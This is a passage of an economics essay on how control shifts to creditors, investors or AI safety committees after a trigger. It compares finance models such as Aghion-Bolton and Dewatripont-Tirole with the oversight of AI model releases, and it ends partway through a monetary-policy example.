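# Bias and competence of the party that takes control after a trigger, from creditors to AI safety bodies

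## What passes to the new decision-maker, and the two ways it can decide badly

Many agreements give a decision to one party but pass it to another when a stated condition is met. A firm's owners run it, but its creditors gain power over it if it stops paying its debts. Investors in a start-up may take control of its board if earnings fall below an agreed figure. Some AI companies have committees of directors with the power to hold back a model that looks dangerous. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1980s, mostly in finance. Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, gives the usual reason for them, which is that nobody can write a contract that covers every future event, so the parties settle in advance who will decide instead of what the decision will be. That leaves open how well the new decision-maker will decide.

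In June 2026 the lenders of Medallia, an American maker of customer-feedback software, agreed to take it over from its owner, the private equity firm Thoma Bravo. Thoma Bravo had bought Medallia for $6.4 billion in 2021. By early 2026 the company's debt cost roughly $300 million a year to service, against earnings of about $200 million, as Mitchell reported in *Medallia CEO Outlines What's Next After Thoma Bravo Cedes Control to Lenders* (2026). The lenders had asked Thoma Bravo for more than $500 million to reduce the debt. Thoma Bravo refused and lost the $5 billion it had invested, according to Nicastro in *Medallia Lands $150M, New Owners and a Fresh AI Roadmap*. The lenders kept the company open, promised it $150 million of new money and retained its chief executive.

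OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). A safety committee on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can demand safeguards or halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee has these powers under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), whose terms OpenAI accepted when it restructured. On safety questions, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of stockholders.

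The *trigger* is the condition that moves control, such as a default, a failed test or a crossed threshold. The *incumbent* holds control before the trigger, and the *recipient* holds it afterwards. *Release authority* is the power to deploy, delay or withdraw an AI model. Neither opening case fits these terms perfectly, since Medallia changed hands by negotiation and OpenAI's committee can act without waiting for a threshold. Venture capital contracts fit better. Hart describes a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of 213 investments in 119 young companies. The investors could gain control of the votes or the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and control moved back toward the entrepreneur if the company did well.

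A trigger determines only who decides. Loan contracts contain covenants, promises about the borrower's finances that the borrower can break without missing a payment. In *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress*, Noto (2026) reported figures from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey showing that defaults on loans by private funds rose from 0.8 to 1.5 percent of outstanding principal in the third quarter of 2026. Broken covenants accounted for about 98 percent of the rise. Chris Cessna of the bank added that a breach "often ends in a waiver or amendment rather than a loss." The number of triggers is therefore a poor guide to how often the party that takes control stops anything.

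### A veto, a choice or the whole operation

The amount of control that passes also varies. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides decision-making into four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it and monitoring the result. In the organizations studied, contracts separated ratifying and monitoring from initiating and implementing. A recipient with a veto only ratifies. The incumbent still proposes and builds, and the recipient judges whether each proposal is bad enough to stop. A committee can do that without knowing how to train a model, provided its members can read the test results and have some idea of what the tests leave out.

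A decision-maker choosing among a few options needs to know more. A lender whose borrower has broken a covenant can waive the breach, rewrite the terms or enforce the loan, and to choose well it must forecast how the firm would fare under each. There are similar options for AI releases. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune (2025) republished, that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." A government can also ask for a partial release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a small set of government-approved partners. Middle options like these make it easier to be cautious, because a recipient with doubts can narrow or postpone a release without cancelling it. But they also create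 new ways to be wrong, because the recipient now has to know whether the mitigation would work, or whether the partners are the right ones.

Running the whole operation is a different job, because the recipient must come up with the options itself and then hire, set prices and plan. Medallia's incoming owners are financial institutions with "no background in software operations", according to MarTech's *Medallia survived, but the real story should worry marketers* (2026). They have acquired that skill by keeping the existing managers, but they then rely on those managers for much of what they know about the business.

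*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A superior can overrule a subordinate at any time, but if she knows little and their aims are close enough, she does better to approve his proposal than to risk choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority. The same can happen after a trigger if the party that takes control depends on the incumbent for information. OpenAI says its leadership briefs the safety committee on the evaluations of major models, so leadership supplies at least part of the information the committee uses to judge it.

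Two other things can keep a party with the right to stop an activity from stopping it. One is *forbearance*, an official's failure to use a power when its conditions are met. The other is *renegotiation*, a bargain after the trigger in which one side pays or persuades the other to change its decision. Hart points out that such bargains work better in one direction. An investor can pay an entrepreneur to close a failing project, but the entrepreneur, who needed an investor because he lacked money, usually can't pay the investor to keep it open.

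### Two errors and four sources

A recipient that must choose between stopping and continuing can make two kinds of error: a *needless stop*, which halts something that should have continued, and a *missed stop*, which lets something continue that should have been halted. With a given amount of information, reducing one kind of error increases the other. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* describes the same tradeoff in medicine, where a doctor who refers patients to a cancer specialist on weaker suspicion sends more of those who need one but also more who do not.

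How much suspicion should be enough depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that continuing would do harm, *M* the cost of a missed stop and *N* the cost of a needless one. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*N*, that is, when *p* > *N* / (*N* + *M*).

If a missed stop is nine times as bad as a needless one, the cutoff for stopping is a 10 percent chance of harm. A recipient with sound values and beliefs would halt a case with an 11 percent chance of harm, even though most such cases would have turned out fine. Frequent needless stops are therefore not, on their own, a sign of bias.

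Now take a case in which the true chance of harm is 8 percent. It should continue. Four quite different recipients would halt it.

The first kind of recipient has a *bias of values*, which means the costs and benefits it counts differ from society's. If it counts only half of what a stop would destroy, its cutoff drops from 10 to about 5 percent, and it says no. It may be leaving out a *private benefit*, a gain from continuing that only the incumbent enjoys. Hart's examples include an entrepreneur's satisfaction in the work and the reputation that success would bring. An investor who cares only about cash gives these no weight, and the best-known model of control in finance, by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, is based on that conflict. The incumbent can have the opposite bias if it enjoys the private benefit while others bear most of the losses.

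A recipient with a *bias of beliefs* weighs the costs as society would, but its estimates are systematically more pessimistic or optimistic than the evidence supports. If it estimates the 8 percent as 12 percent, it stops.

Lack of information, unlike gloom, can lead a recipient to stop either too many cases or too few. Suppose a recipient has sound values and does not exaggerate risk, but cannot tell this case from others that met the same trigger. If 15 percent of those cases would do harm, it estimates a 15 percent risk and stops them all. If only 5 percent would, it lets them all through, including the dangerous ones. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior will not start a project on her own because some of the possible projects are very bad, but she approves one that an informed subordinate recommends.

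Lack of operating skill matters only when the recipient has to run the operation itself. It may know that the chance of harm was 8 percent under the incumbent and would be 12 percent under its own management. Stopping is then the right decision for that recipient. If there was a mistake, it was giving the recipient the operation when a veto would have been enough.

An outside observer sees all four refuse, but the remedies have little in common. Better data would not stop a creditor from ignoring the founder's losses, and a committee that cannot interpret an evaluation would be no more able to do so under a wider legal duty.

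In real decisions, ignorance can be mistaken for caution. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) studies radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. In its estimated model, radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false diagnosis, so the less skilled ones sensibly diagnose on weaker evidence. An observer who saw only the number of diagnoses might call them timid. Differences in skill explain 39 percent of the variation in diagnostic decisions, and policies that improve skill do better than a uniform guideline. These findings depend on how the model represents radiologists' preferences, but they are a good reason not to assume that a high rate of stopping reflects temperament.

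### What an outsider can observe

Signal detection theory, the statistical account of yes-or-no judgments that the referral study uses, offers a way to separate caution from competence. Let *H* be the share of harmful cases that a recipient stops and *F* the share of sound cases it stops. The standard measure of its ability to tell them apart, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* sets out for visual perception, is

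*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A recipient that stops 84 percent of harmful cases and 16 percent of sound ones scores about 2. So does one that stops 98 percent and 50 percent; it is far more cautious but no worse informed. One that stops 84 percent and 50 percent scores about 1, and it really does know less. (In this literature "bias" means any shift of the cutoff, including a shift that the costs justify. It is not a term of blame.)

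*F* is hard to determine because it requires knowing which of the stopped cases were sound. People can see the harm that follows when a recipient lets something continue, but when it stops something, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes a similar problem in predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery anyone can observe. It proposes asking experts what would have happened in the uncertain cases. Their guesses are imperfect, but there may be nothing better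 for a liquidated firm or an unreleased model.

The American toy chain Toys "R" Us shows how stubborn the problem is. It entered bankruptcy in September 2017 and held advanced talks with the investment firm Sycamore Partners, which considered keeping half of its 800 US stores open. The talks collapsed in February 2018, when senior creditors decided that a liquidation would pay them more, according to Bloomberg's *Toys 'R' Us Had Advanced Talks With Sycamore Before Liquidating* (2018). About 33,000 US jobs were lost. The chain had just had a bad holiday season and had found no alternative despite winning an extra month to look for one, so the liquidation may not have been as needless as it looks. That October the lenders cancelled an auction of the brand and planned to revive it themselves, as Fortune's *Toys 'R' Us Lenders Planning to Revive Brand and Reopen Stores* (2018) reported. Their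 change of plan could reflect regret, but it also fits their reason for turning from a sale to liquidation after the holidays, which was that the brand was worth more apart from the stores. The half-sized chain was never tried, and even a perfect forecast of its profits would not settle how much weight the jobs deserved.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by comparing strict and lenient decision-makers who face similar cases. The lenient ones let through some cases that the strict ones would have stopped, so researchers can see how those cases turn out. Chan and colleagues warn that these comparisons can be badly misleading when the decision-makers also differ in skill.

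Whoever designs a trigger therefore has three questions to ask about the recipient. Is it biased in its values or beliefs? Is it competent, with both the information and whatever operating skill the transfer demands? If it leans toward stopping, is that a defect or the reason for choosing it, perhaps because the incumbent leans the other way?

Formal models are most useful for asking whether a bias is desirable, because the modeler specifies society's costs and can compare the recipient's choice with the best one. They can also show how ignorance affects a decision, but they cannot measure how biased or ignorant any actual creditor is. Laboratory experiments can measure bias fairly cleanly because the experimenter controls what people know and what they stand to gain, though the stakes are small and the setting is artificial. Field studies of creditors follow real firms after control has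 moved, but they often cannot separate bias from competence. Studies and case reports of public authorities also bear on both, and they are the natural place to look for forbearance and other failures to stop something that should have been stopped. The record of bodies with a say over AI releases is short and partly confidential, and it shows more about their competence, through what they know and whom they employ, than about whether their decisions were right.

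## Models of why a creditor in control stops too much

A party that takes control can know everything about a project and still stop it when it should continue. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) models this with one entrepreneur and one investor. The investor has the same information as the entrepreneur and does not exaggerate the risks, but she stops the project too often because part of the value lost by stopping belongs to the entrepreneur.

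The entrepreneur has a project but no money. The investor can pay its cost, *K*, but will only do so if she expects to get *K* back. They sign a contract and work begins. Both then learn whether the state of the world is good or bad, and someone must choose between two actions. In lecture slides on the model, Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School treats the choice as whether to expand, which makes sense only in the good state. In either state, the entrepreneur wants to expand and the investor does not. Each action produces some money, which the contract can divide, and some private benefit for the entrepreneur.

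The contract cannot name the right action for each state, because no court could check which state had occurred. *Financial contracts and contingent control rights* (Vauhkonen, 2003) suggests thinking of the state as the quality of the project. Both parties learn the quality as the work goes on, but they may be unable to measure or describe it well enough to write a clause about it. A court can check a signal correlated with quality, such as short-term profit, so the contract can make control and the split of the money depend on that signal.

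If one party preferred the right action in both states, the contract could give that party permanent control. But if each party prefers the right action in only one state, whichever party has permanent control will want the wrong action in the other.

### Two cases, with each party right once

In Hart's numerical version, continuing the project gives the entrepreneur a private benefit worth 100. The entrepreneur owns a tenth of the project's cash, and the investor owns the rest. Continuing loses either 200 or 80 in cash compared with stopping now.

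| Effect of continuing | If it loses 200 | If it loses 80 |
|---|---|---|
| On the entrepreneur | 100 − 20 = +80 | 100 − 8 = +92 |
| On the investor | −180 | −72 |
| On both together | −100 | +20 |
| Right decision | Stop | Continue |

The entrepreneur continues in both cases and the investor stops in both. Continuing costs the pair 100 when the loss is 200, and stopping costs them 20 when the loss is 80.

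The right rule is to stop when the loss exceeds 100. The investor stops at any loss, while the entrepreneur, who bears only a tenth of it, would continue until it passed 1,000. A larger share of the cash would bring his cutoff closer to the right one. With half the cash he would stop at 200, and with all of it at 100. But if he received all the cash, Hart points out, the investor would get none of her money back, so the project would never start. Giving her all the cash and all the control would pay her as much as possible, but nobody with control would then take the private benefit into account.

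This investor understands the business, and her only fault is a bias of values. She knows that the loss is 80, and she may well know that the entrepreneur values the project at 100. She has correctly calculated what is best for herself, so a technical adviser or ten years in the industry would not change her decision, but a payment of 73 would.

How serious that fault is depends on which private benefits make up the 100. Hart also counts hiring incompetent relatives and diverting money to other firms as private benefits. There is some reason to include a founder's pride when adding up the benefits to society, but less reason to include a cousin's unearned salary. If such salaries made up most of the 100, many of the investor's stops would not be needless. In the retrospective essay *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, Bolton (2014), one of the model's inventors,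 concedes that the notion of private benefits is "somewhat vague" and that this makes the model hard to use in practice.

### Moving control on a signal

Each party makes the right decision in one case, so the natural remedy is to give it control in that case. With a perfect signal of which case holds, the decision would always be right. An imperfect signal comes close to that result, as Hart's numbers show.

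Suppose the two losses are equally likely and, for the moment, that the parties do not bargain. Permanent control by the entrepreneur wastes 100 half the time, or 50 on average. Permanent control by the investor wastes 20 half the time, or 10 on average. If control follows a signal that is right with probability *a* in either case, the average waste is

(1 − *a*) × (100 + 20) / 2 = 60(1 − *a*).

The figure is 6 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.6 at 99 percent. But if the signal is right less than five-sixths of the time, the parties would do better to leave the investor in control permanently, even though she is biased, because a poor trigger sometimes leaves the incumbent in charge when his mistake is expensive.

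Real contracts must deal with more than two events. In Hart's summary of Aghion and Bolton's rule, the parties rank events by how much damage a ruthless pursuit of cash would do in each. They give the investor control first in the events where that damage is smallest, then in further events until she expects to recover her money.

This rule does not require control to pass only after bad news. Hart imagines a start-up that succeeds so well that its creative founder is no longer the right person to run it. The founder will resist replacement because he enjoys the job, so the investor should take control after good news. Kaplan and Strömberg did not find this pattern in the venture capital contracts they studied. Hart tentatively suggests that a founder who expects to lose the firm if it thrives has less reason to work for its success, and may even waste money so that a good result looks like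 a bad one. Yerramilli's theory makes no assumption about private benefits, yet in it investors take control only after poor performance. The fact that investors usually take control after bad news is therefore weak evidence that private benefits drive these contracts.

### Who can pay whom

Hart's figures also show why renegotiation can correct a missed stop but leave a needless one in place. If the loss is 200 and the entrepreneur is in control, stopping would cost him 80 and save the investor 180, so she can pay him an amount in between to close the project. If the loss is 80 and the investor is in control, continuing would cost her 72 and is worth 92 to him, so a payment between those figures would keep the project open. But he has no money to pay her and can't transfer his private benefit, and his tenth of the cash would be worth 72 only if the project still had 720 to pay out.

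If both bargains were possible, it would hardly matter who had control. By the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain freely will reach the efficient decision whoever holds the right to decide. In this model, the entrepreneur's lack of money prevents that outcome.

The entrepreneur accepts an occasional needless stop because giving the investor control helps get the project funded. If the entrepreneur always had control, the investor could still pay him to stop whenever stopping was right. But Powell (2018), in *EC 2010B*, a set of lecture notes for doctoral students, explains that an investor who must pay the entrepreneur to behave well keeps little for herself, and if she foresees that, she may not invest. Giving her control reduces the project's total value but increases the amount she receives.

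Vauhkonen's 2003 paper has a numerical example that makes this concrete. Two of its three states are enough here.

| | Action the entrepreneur prefers | Action the investor prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | 100 in money, 150 in private benefit | 200 in money, no private benefit |
| Bad state | No money, 30 in private benefit | 60 in money, no private benefit |

The entrepreneur's preferred action is better in the good state, where it produces 250 rather than 200, and the investor's is better in the bad state, where it produces 60 rather than 30. Suppose the states are equally likely, the contract gives all the money to the investor, and the entrepreneur drives the hardest possible bargain. If the entrepreneur always has control, the investor gets 100 in the good state and nothing in the bad state, because he demands the full 60 for taking her preferred action. She therefore averages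 50. If she always has control, she averages 130, but the good state produces 50 less than it could. If he has control in the good state and she has it in the bad state, she averages 80 and the better action is taken in both.

A project that costs 70 will therefore find no investor if the entrepreneur insists on keeping control. It goes ahead under switching control, and nothing is wasted. A project that costs 120 can go ahead only if the entrepreneur gives up control in every state.

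### Vauhkonen's condition

Vauhkonen (2004), in *Essays on financial contracting*, showed that Aghion and Bolton needed a further condition for their claim that, for some expensive projects, switching control is strictly better than leaving the investor in control throughout. Vauhkonen found a contract they had overlooked, in which the investor always has control but the entrepreneur receives a share of the money after a good signal and none after a bad one.

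With the figures above, the share is a half. In the good state, the investor's preferred action yields 200, of which she would keep 100. The entrepreneur offers to give up his half if she takes his preferred action instead. That action yields only 100, but she now keeps all of it, so she loses nothing by agreeing. He gives up 100 in cash for 150 in private benefit. The investor takes the right action while keeping control, and with a perfect signal she averages 80, the same as under switching control.

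The contracts come apart only when the signal reads "good" and the state is bad. Under switching control the entrepreneur is then in charge, and bargaining leaves the investor with nothing. Under the rival contract she takes her own preferred action and keeps half of 60. In general, write *E* for the money from the entrepreneur's preferred action and *I* for the money from the investor's. Switching control gives her more only if

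*E*(bad) > *I*(bad) × *E*(good) / *I*(good).

The condition requires that the entrepreneur's favorite action lose a smaller share of the money in the bad state than in the good one. In the figures here, the left side is 0 and the right side is 30, so the condition fails. It also fails in Aghion and Bolton's numerical example, where the left side is 25 less than the right, so no project cost in that example makes switching control strictly best.

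This shows that returning control to the incumbent and giving the incumbent something to bargain with can be substitutes. It does not justify permanent control by the entrepreneur, nor does it help an entrepreneur who has nothing to offer. Bolton similarly writes that an entrepreneur under investor control may do well to build up cash reserves and use them to persuade the investor to choose the project the entrepreneur prefers.

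In the third state of Vauhkonen's 2003 example, the parties can compromise. The entrepreneur's favorite action yields 90 in private benefit and no money, the investor's yields 90 in money and no private benefit, and a middle action yields 60 in money and 50 in private benefit. Suppose both must agree on an action, and a coin toss decides who has control if they don't. Each expects 45 from the toss, so both prefer the middle action. An independent director with a casting vote could replace the coin toss. Control could then pass in stages, to both parties after middling news and to the investor alone after bad news. But this result depends on what happens if the parties disagree. Models usually assume that disagreement brings the firm to a standstill, and in Aghion and Bolton's model the entrepreneur can use that threat to take the whole surplus.

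### The version about optimism

In the first version of Aghion and Bolton's model, Bolton recalls, the conflict between entrepreneur and investor came from different beliefs about the odds rather than from private benefits. The entrepreneur was generally more optimistic about risky investments, and because he had little to lose if they failed, no division of the money could align their aims. He would fight to keep control where they disagreed most and concede it where they disagreed little. The disagreement was likely to grow as the venture's prospects improved, so control would pass to the investor in bad times, much as it does with debt.

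Colleagues almost unanimously advised them to change this, so they replaced the optimism with private benefits. According to Bolton, contract theorists at the time would not accept both incomplete contracts and differences of opinion in one paper. He regards the new model as in a way more general, since a modeler can rewrite any difference of opinion as a private benefit of a particular form but cannot always do the reverse.

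A model in which the investor and the entrepreneur value different things may be mathematically interchangeable with one in which they disagree about the odds, but the investor's decision to stop has to be judged differently in each. If they value different things, adding up their gains and losses shows whether the stop was needless. If they disagree about the odds, the judgment depends on whose estimate was right, so the same stop could be a mistake or a sensible decision.

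The optimism version is also awkward to apply to questions of safety. It leaves the incumbent in control exactly where the two sides disagree most, because that is where the entrepreneur values control most, regardless of which side is more likely to be correct.

### Recipients who cannot run what they take over

Other models assume that creditors lack the skill to operate the assets. Bolton and Scharfstein (1996), in *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors*, study a manager who borrows to buy two assets. In Goldstein's exposition, the assets earn a later cash flow of *y* if the manager keeps running them, a fraction of *y* if another manager buys them, and nothing if the investors run them. A creditor who takes over must therefore sell to someone competent or bargain with the manager who defaulted.

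A default can happen because the project produced no cash or because the manager kept the cash, and the contract's terms cannot depend on which occurred. If creditors always let defaulters continue, every manager would default, so the contract lets the creditor liquidate after some defaults.

Powell works through a closely related model in which the probability of liquidation after a missed payment is

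*K* / (*qp* + (1 − *q*)*L*),

where *q* is the chance that the project produces cash early on, *p* is what continuing would later earn, and *L* is what liquidation brings. Suppose *K* is 44, *q* is 0.8, *p* is 100 and *L* is 40. The creditor then liquidates after half of all missed payments. That threat is just enough to make a manager who has cash pay 50 rather than pretend to have none. Every manager with cash pays, so every liquidation falls on one who was honest and unlucky, and each destroys 60 of value. All the stops in this model are needless when they happen. The parties agree to them in advance because the creditor would not have lent otherwise, which is an early instance of choosing a recipient for its readiness to stop.

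Once the creditor here has the right to liquidate, she gains nothing from continuing, because the manager will keep all the later cash. As in Aghion and Bolton's model, she ignores a benefit that goes to someone else, though here that benefit is money rather than satisfaction.

The number of creditors matters because an unskilled recipient depends on finding a buyer. Suppose *y* is 100 and another manager could earn 80. A single creditor and a buyer would split the 80 equally. If the buyer's cost of entering negotiations is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, a buyer will appear 80 percent of the time, and the creditor can expect 32. Now suppose two creditors hold one asset each, and the assets would earn the manager only 20 apiece if separated. The buyer needs both creditors, and on the standard bargaining assumptions they take 48 of the 80 between them. A buyer is then less likely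 to appear, and the creditors' expected proceeds fall to just under 31. But a manager who defaults with cash in hand and tries to buy the assets back now keeps only 40 instead of 50. Divided control therefore deters default but does damage when the default is beyond the manager's control, as Bolton and Scharfstein say of debt that is hard to renegotiate.

In *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, Hart and Moore assume that an entrepreneur cannot transfer his skills to anyone else or commit to never walking away. Suppose a firm is worth 100 with the entrepreneur and 40 without him, and owes its lender 70. The entrepreneur can threaten to leave unless the lender settles for 50, and the lender has reason to accept because it would have only 40 if he left. A lender who foresees this will not let the debt grow so large, so Hart and Moore find an upper limit on what the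 entrepreneur can owe at any date.

An investor who cannot run the firm may want it to continue but need the incumbent to run it. Her real authority then depends on his staying, even though she has full formal authority.

### The premises applied to AI releases

Some of Aghion and Bolton's premises apply well to the decision whether to release an AI model. Nobody can write down what to do about a model that does not yet exist, but a contract or policy can refer to test results. The developer gains revenue, reputation and perhaps a lead over rivals, while other people bear much of any harm.

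The party that takes control fits the model less well. Aghion and Bolton's investor ignores benefits that only the entrepreneur enjoys, but a safety body's mandate may determine what it ignores. OpenAI's safety committee must set aside stockholders' interests but serve all of humanity, so it should count a model's benefits to users. In a hypothetical example, a release brings the developer 60 in profit and users 40 in benefits, and causes expected harm of either 80 or 30.

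| Decision-maker | If harm is 80 | If harm is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Society, counting everything | +20, release | +70, release |
| Developer bearing a tenth of the harm | +52, release | +57, release |
| Committee counting users and harm | −40, stop | +10, release |
| Body counting only harm | −80, stop | −30, stop |

Only the body that considers harm alone behaves like Aghion and Bolton's investor. The committee makes one needless stop, at a harm of 80, and even that one may not be needless. If half of the developer's gain of 60 is business taken from competitors, society gains only 70 from the release, which is less than the harm, so the committee was right to stop it. The developer would release at any harm below 600. In practice, a committee whose mandate includes users may still act like the harm-only body if people blame it for accidents but never for delays.

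The reason for accepting needless stops also differs between finance and AI safety. In finance, the investor needs control because otherwise she might not get her money back. A safety body has usually put up no money, so it needs a different reason, which may be stronger. In Hart's example, the party who bears the loss from continuing can pay the incumbent to stop. The people whom an AI model might harm are scattered, and most of them do not know they are at risk, so they cannot get together and pay a developer to hold the model back. Because bargaining will not correct a developer's failure to stop when it should, somebody else needs the power to stop it.

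The difference in wealth is also reversed in the AI case. In Aghion and Bolton's model, the entrepreneur is too poor to pay the creditor to let the project continue. A leading AI developer is rich, while the committee, nonprofit or public evaluator overseeing it usually is not.

A rich incumbent does not by itself lead to wrong decisions. If Hart's entrepreneur has plenty of money and the investor is in control, he pays her between 72 and 92 when the loss is 80, and the project rightly continues. When the loss is 200, she wants at least 180 but continuing is worth only 80 to him, so the project rightly stops. His money prevents the needless stop without keeping the project going when it should stop, because the investor bears the loss herself and takes it into account in the payment she demands.

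A safety body does not bear the loss it guards against. Suppose a harmful release would do 180 of harm to outsiders but only 30 to the body's members, in conscience and reputation. A developer who stands to gain 80 can then pay the members more than 30 to allow the release, and it goes ahead. The outcome depends on the gap between the harm the recipient is supposed to prevent and the part of it that the recipient feels. When the gap is large, the incumbent is most likely to remove the stops it minds most, whether or not they were needless.

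The incumbent can also induce the recipient to give way without paying it cash. It may control the recipient's budget, appointments or access to information, and it can argue that a rival will release a similar AI model anyway. The theoretical model shows only that incumbents would have a motive to use these means; whether they do is an empirical question. Some bargains do give the recipient a good reason to give way. If the incumbent developer spends 30 on safeguards that cut the expected harm from 200 to 60, a release worth 100 becomes worth making. Renegotiation should produce concessions of this kind, which reduce the harm, rather than ones that benefit only the recipient and leave outsiders no better off.

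Bolton and Scharfstein's result on creditors suggests that one safeguard is to require several independent bodies to each consent to a release. Caution is then harder to negotiate away, because an incumbent has to persuade all of them. The drawback, which their model predicts, is that a needless stop also becomes harder to undo.

The triggers also differ. Creditors usually take control after bad results, but a threshold for dangerous capabilities is crossed when a model performs well, so control passes after commercially good news. Hart could imagine this arrangement, but Kaplan and Strömberg did not find it, and Hart's explanation for its absence applies here. A developer who expects to lose release authority when a model does well on a test has a reason to test it less thoroughly, or to stop testing once the score is well below the threshold. In Hart's numerical example, an unreliable signal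 made switching control worse than giving it to a permanently cautious recipient, and here the incumbent may have both the motive and the means to make the signal unreliable.

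## Models in which the bias is the reason for the choice

In Aghion and Bolton's model, a project gets funded only if the parties accept an investor who stops too much, and both would be better off if she stopped only when she should. In other models, society does better with a recipient of control that leans toward stopping than with one that weighs everything correctly, because people change their behavior in advance once they know who will decide. The bias can discipline a manager by frightening him into working harder. It can also lend credibility to a promise that someone with ordinary values would break.

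### A threat that has to be wasteful

Dewatripont and Tirole (1994), in *A Theory of Debt and Equity*, study a manager whose effort nobody else can observe. The manager would rather avoid effort, but it makes a good first-year profit more likely and improves the firm's later prospects. After the first year, investors see the profit and form an impression of the prospects that is too vague to write into a contract. Whichever investors are in control then stop the project or let it continue. Stopping is the safer action, and the manager gets a private benefit only if the project continues.

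Goldstein's lecture slides set out the general version. In a simple case, suppose stopping brings in 100 for certain, while continuing brings in either 200 or nothing. A promising project has a 65 percent chance of the 200, so continuing it is worth 130 on average. A poor one has a 35 percent chance, so continuing it is worth 70. Someone who owned the whole firm would continue the promising project and stop the poor one.

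Now suppose the firm owes 100 to debt holders, and shareholders own whatever is left. If the debt holders stop the project, they collect the full 100. If they continue, they collect it only if the project succeeds, so even a promising project is worth just 65 to them, and they stop both kinds. Shareholders get nothing from stopping, so they continue both kinds. Each group has a bias of values, since neither has misjudged the odds.

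The manager's effort raises the chance of a good first year from 40 to 80 percent, and the chance of a promising project from 40 to 60 percent. He values continuing at 10, and effort lowers his payoff by 3.5.

| When the project continues | Chance if he works | Chance if he coasts | What effort is worth to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever it is promising | 60% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Only if it is promising and the first year was good | 48% | 16% | 3.2 |
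| Whenever the first year was good | 80% | 40% | 4.0 |

Under the first rule, the one a sensible owner would follow, the manager makes little effort. Only the last rule gives the manager enough reason to work hard. To put that rule into practice, the firm gives control to debt holders after a bad year and to shareholders after a good one.

With a hardworking manager, debt holders mistakenly stop a promising project after an unlucky year in 12 percent of cases, and shareholders mistakenly continue a poor one after a lucky year in 32 percent. Each mistake costs 30, which averages 13.2 across all projects. But if a good first year also brings in 100 more than a bad one, the firm earns 184.8 on average with a hardworking manager despite these mistakes, compared with 152 with a coasting manager and no mistakes.

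A single owner could not get the same result by threatening to be harsh. Once the first year is over, the manager's effort can no longer change, so stopping a promising project would only lose money, and the manager knows this. A threat from debt holders is believable because stopping is best for them. Ordinary short-term debt can put them in charge at the right moment if the firm promises a payment equal to the profit at which control should change hands, since it then defaults if it earns less.

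The size of the bias can also be adjusted. If the firm owed its debt holders 160 instead of 100, continuing a promising project would be worth 104 to them and continuing a poor one 56, so they would make the right choice in both cases. Goldstein points out that short-term debt biases creditors toward liquidation and long-term debt toward continuing, since creditors who are owed more later care more about how well the firm might do.

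Renegotiation rescued good projects in Hart's example, but it is harmful here. Continuing a promising project costs the debt holders 35 and brings the shareholders 65, so after a bad year shareholders with money would pay debt holders to keep it open. After a good year, debt holders would pay shareholders to close a poor project. Each bargain benefits both parties when they make it, but together the bargains return the firm to the first row of the table, and a manager who expects them has no reason to work.

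### Whether the threat would work on an AI developer

The discipline argument applies to AI only if a developer who fears losing release authority responds with more safety work. That depends first on who would bear the loss. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the manager who does the work is also the one harmed if the project is stopped. In an AI company, executives decide how much time and computing power safety staff receive, so the threat has to matter to the executives. A committee that can delay only minor products may not worry anyone who controls a budget.

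The trigger must also depend on effort. If effort raised the chance of a good result only from 40 to 50 percent, the last rule in the table would make effort worth 1.0 to the manager, and he would not work hard. The result of a test of how well a model's safeguards resist attack depends on how hard the developer worked on them, but whether a model reaches a threshold for dangerous capabilities depends mostly on how capable it is. Transferring control at such a threshold therefore doesn't discipline the developer unless it can keep control by proving that its safeguards are strong, though there may be other good reasons for the transfer.

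The lenient half of the scheme is harder to accept. Shareholders who continue a poor project after a good year lose their own and their creditors' money. A recipient that approved a dubious AI model because the developer's last one was safe would be risking other people's safety. Without that leniency, the arrangement is the one in the second row, where effort is worth 3.2 and costs 3.5. A larger loss could make up the difference, since the second row would be enough if the manager valued continuing at 11 instead of 10.

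### A central banker who dislikes inflation too much

The credibility argument comes from monetary policy. Workers sign wage contracts based on the inflation they expect, and the central bank then sets inflation. If prices rise faster than workers expected, firms' revenues rise faster than their wage bills, and they produce more. A central bank that wants more output than the economy normally produces is therefore tempted to push inflation above what workers expected. Workers anticipate this and ask for higher wages at the start, so the country ends up with inflation and no extra output.

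Viegi (2012), in *The Barro-Gordon Model*, derives this result from two equations. In slightly simplified notation, output is

*y* = *y\** + *b*(*π* − *πᵉ*) + *ε*,

where *y\** is normal output, *π* is inflation, *πᵉ* is the inflation that workers expected and *ε* is a shock that arrives after they have signed. Society's loss is

*L* = *aπ*² + (*y* − *y\** − *G*)².

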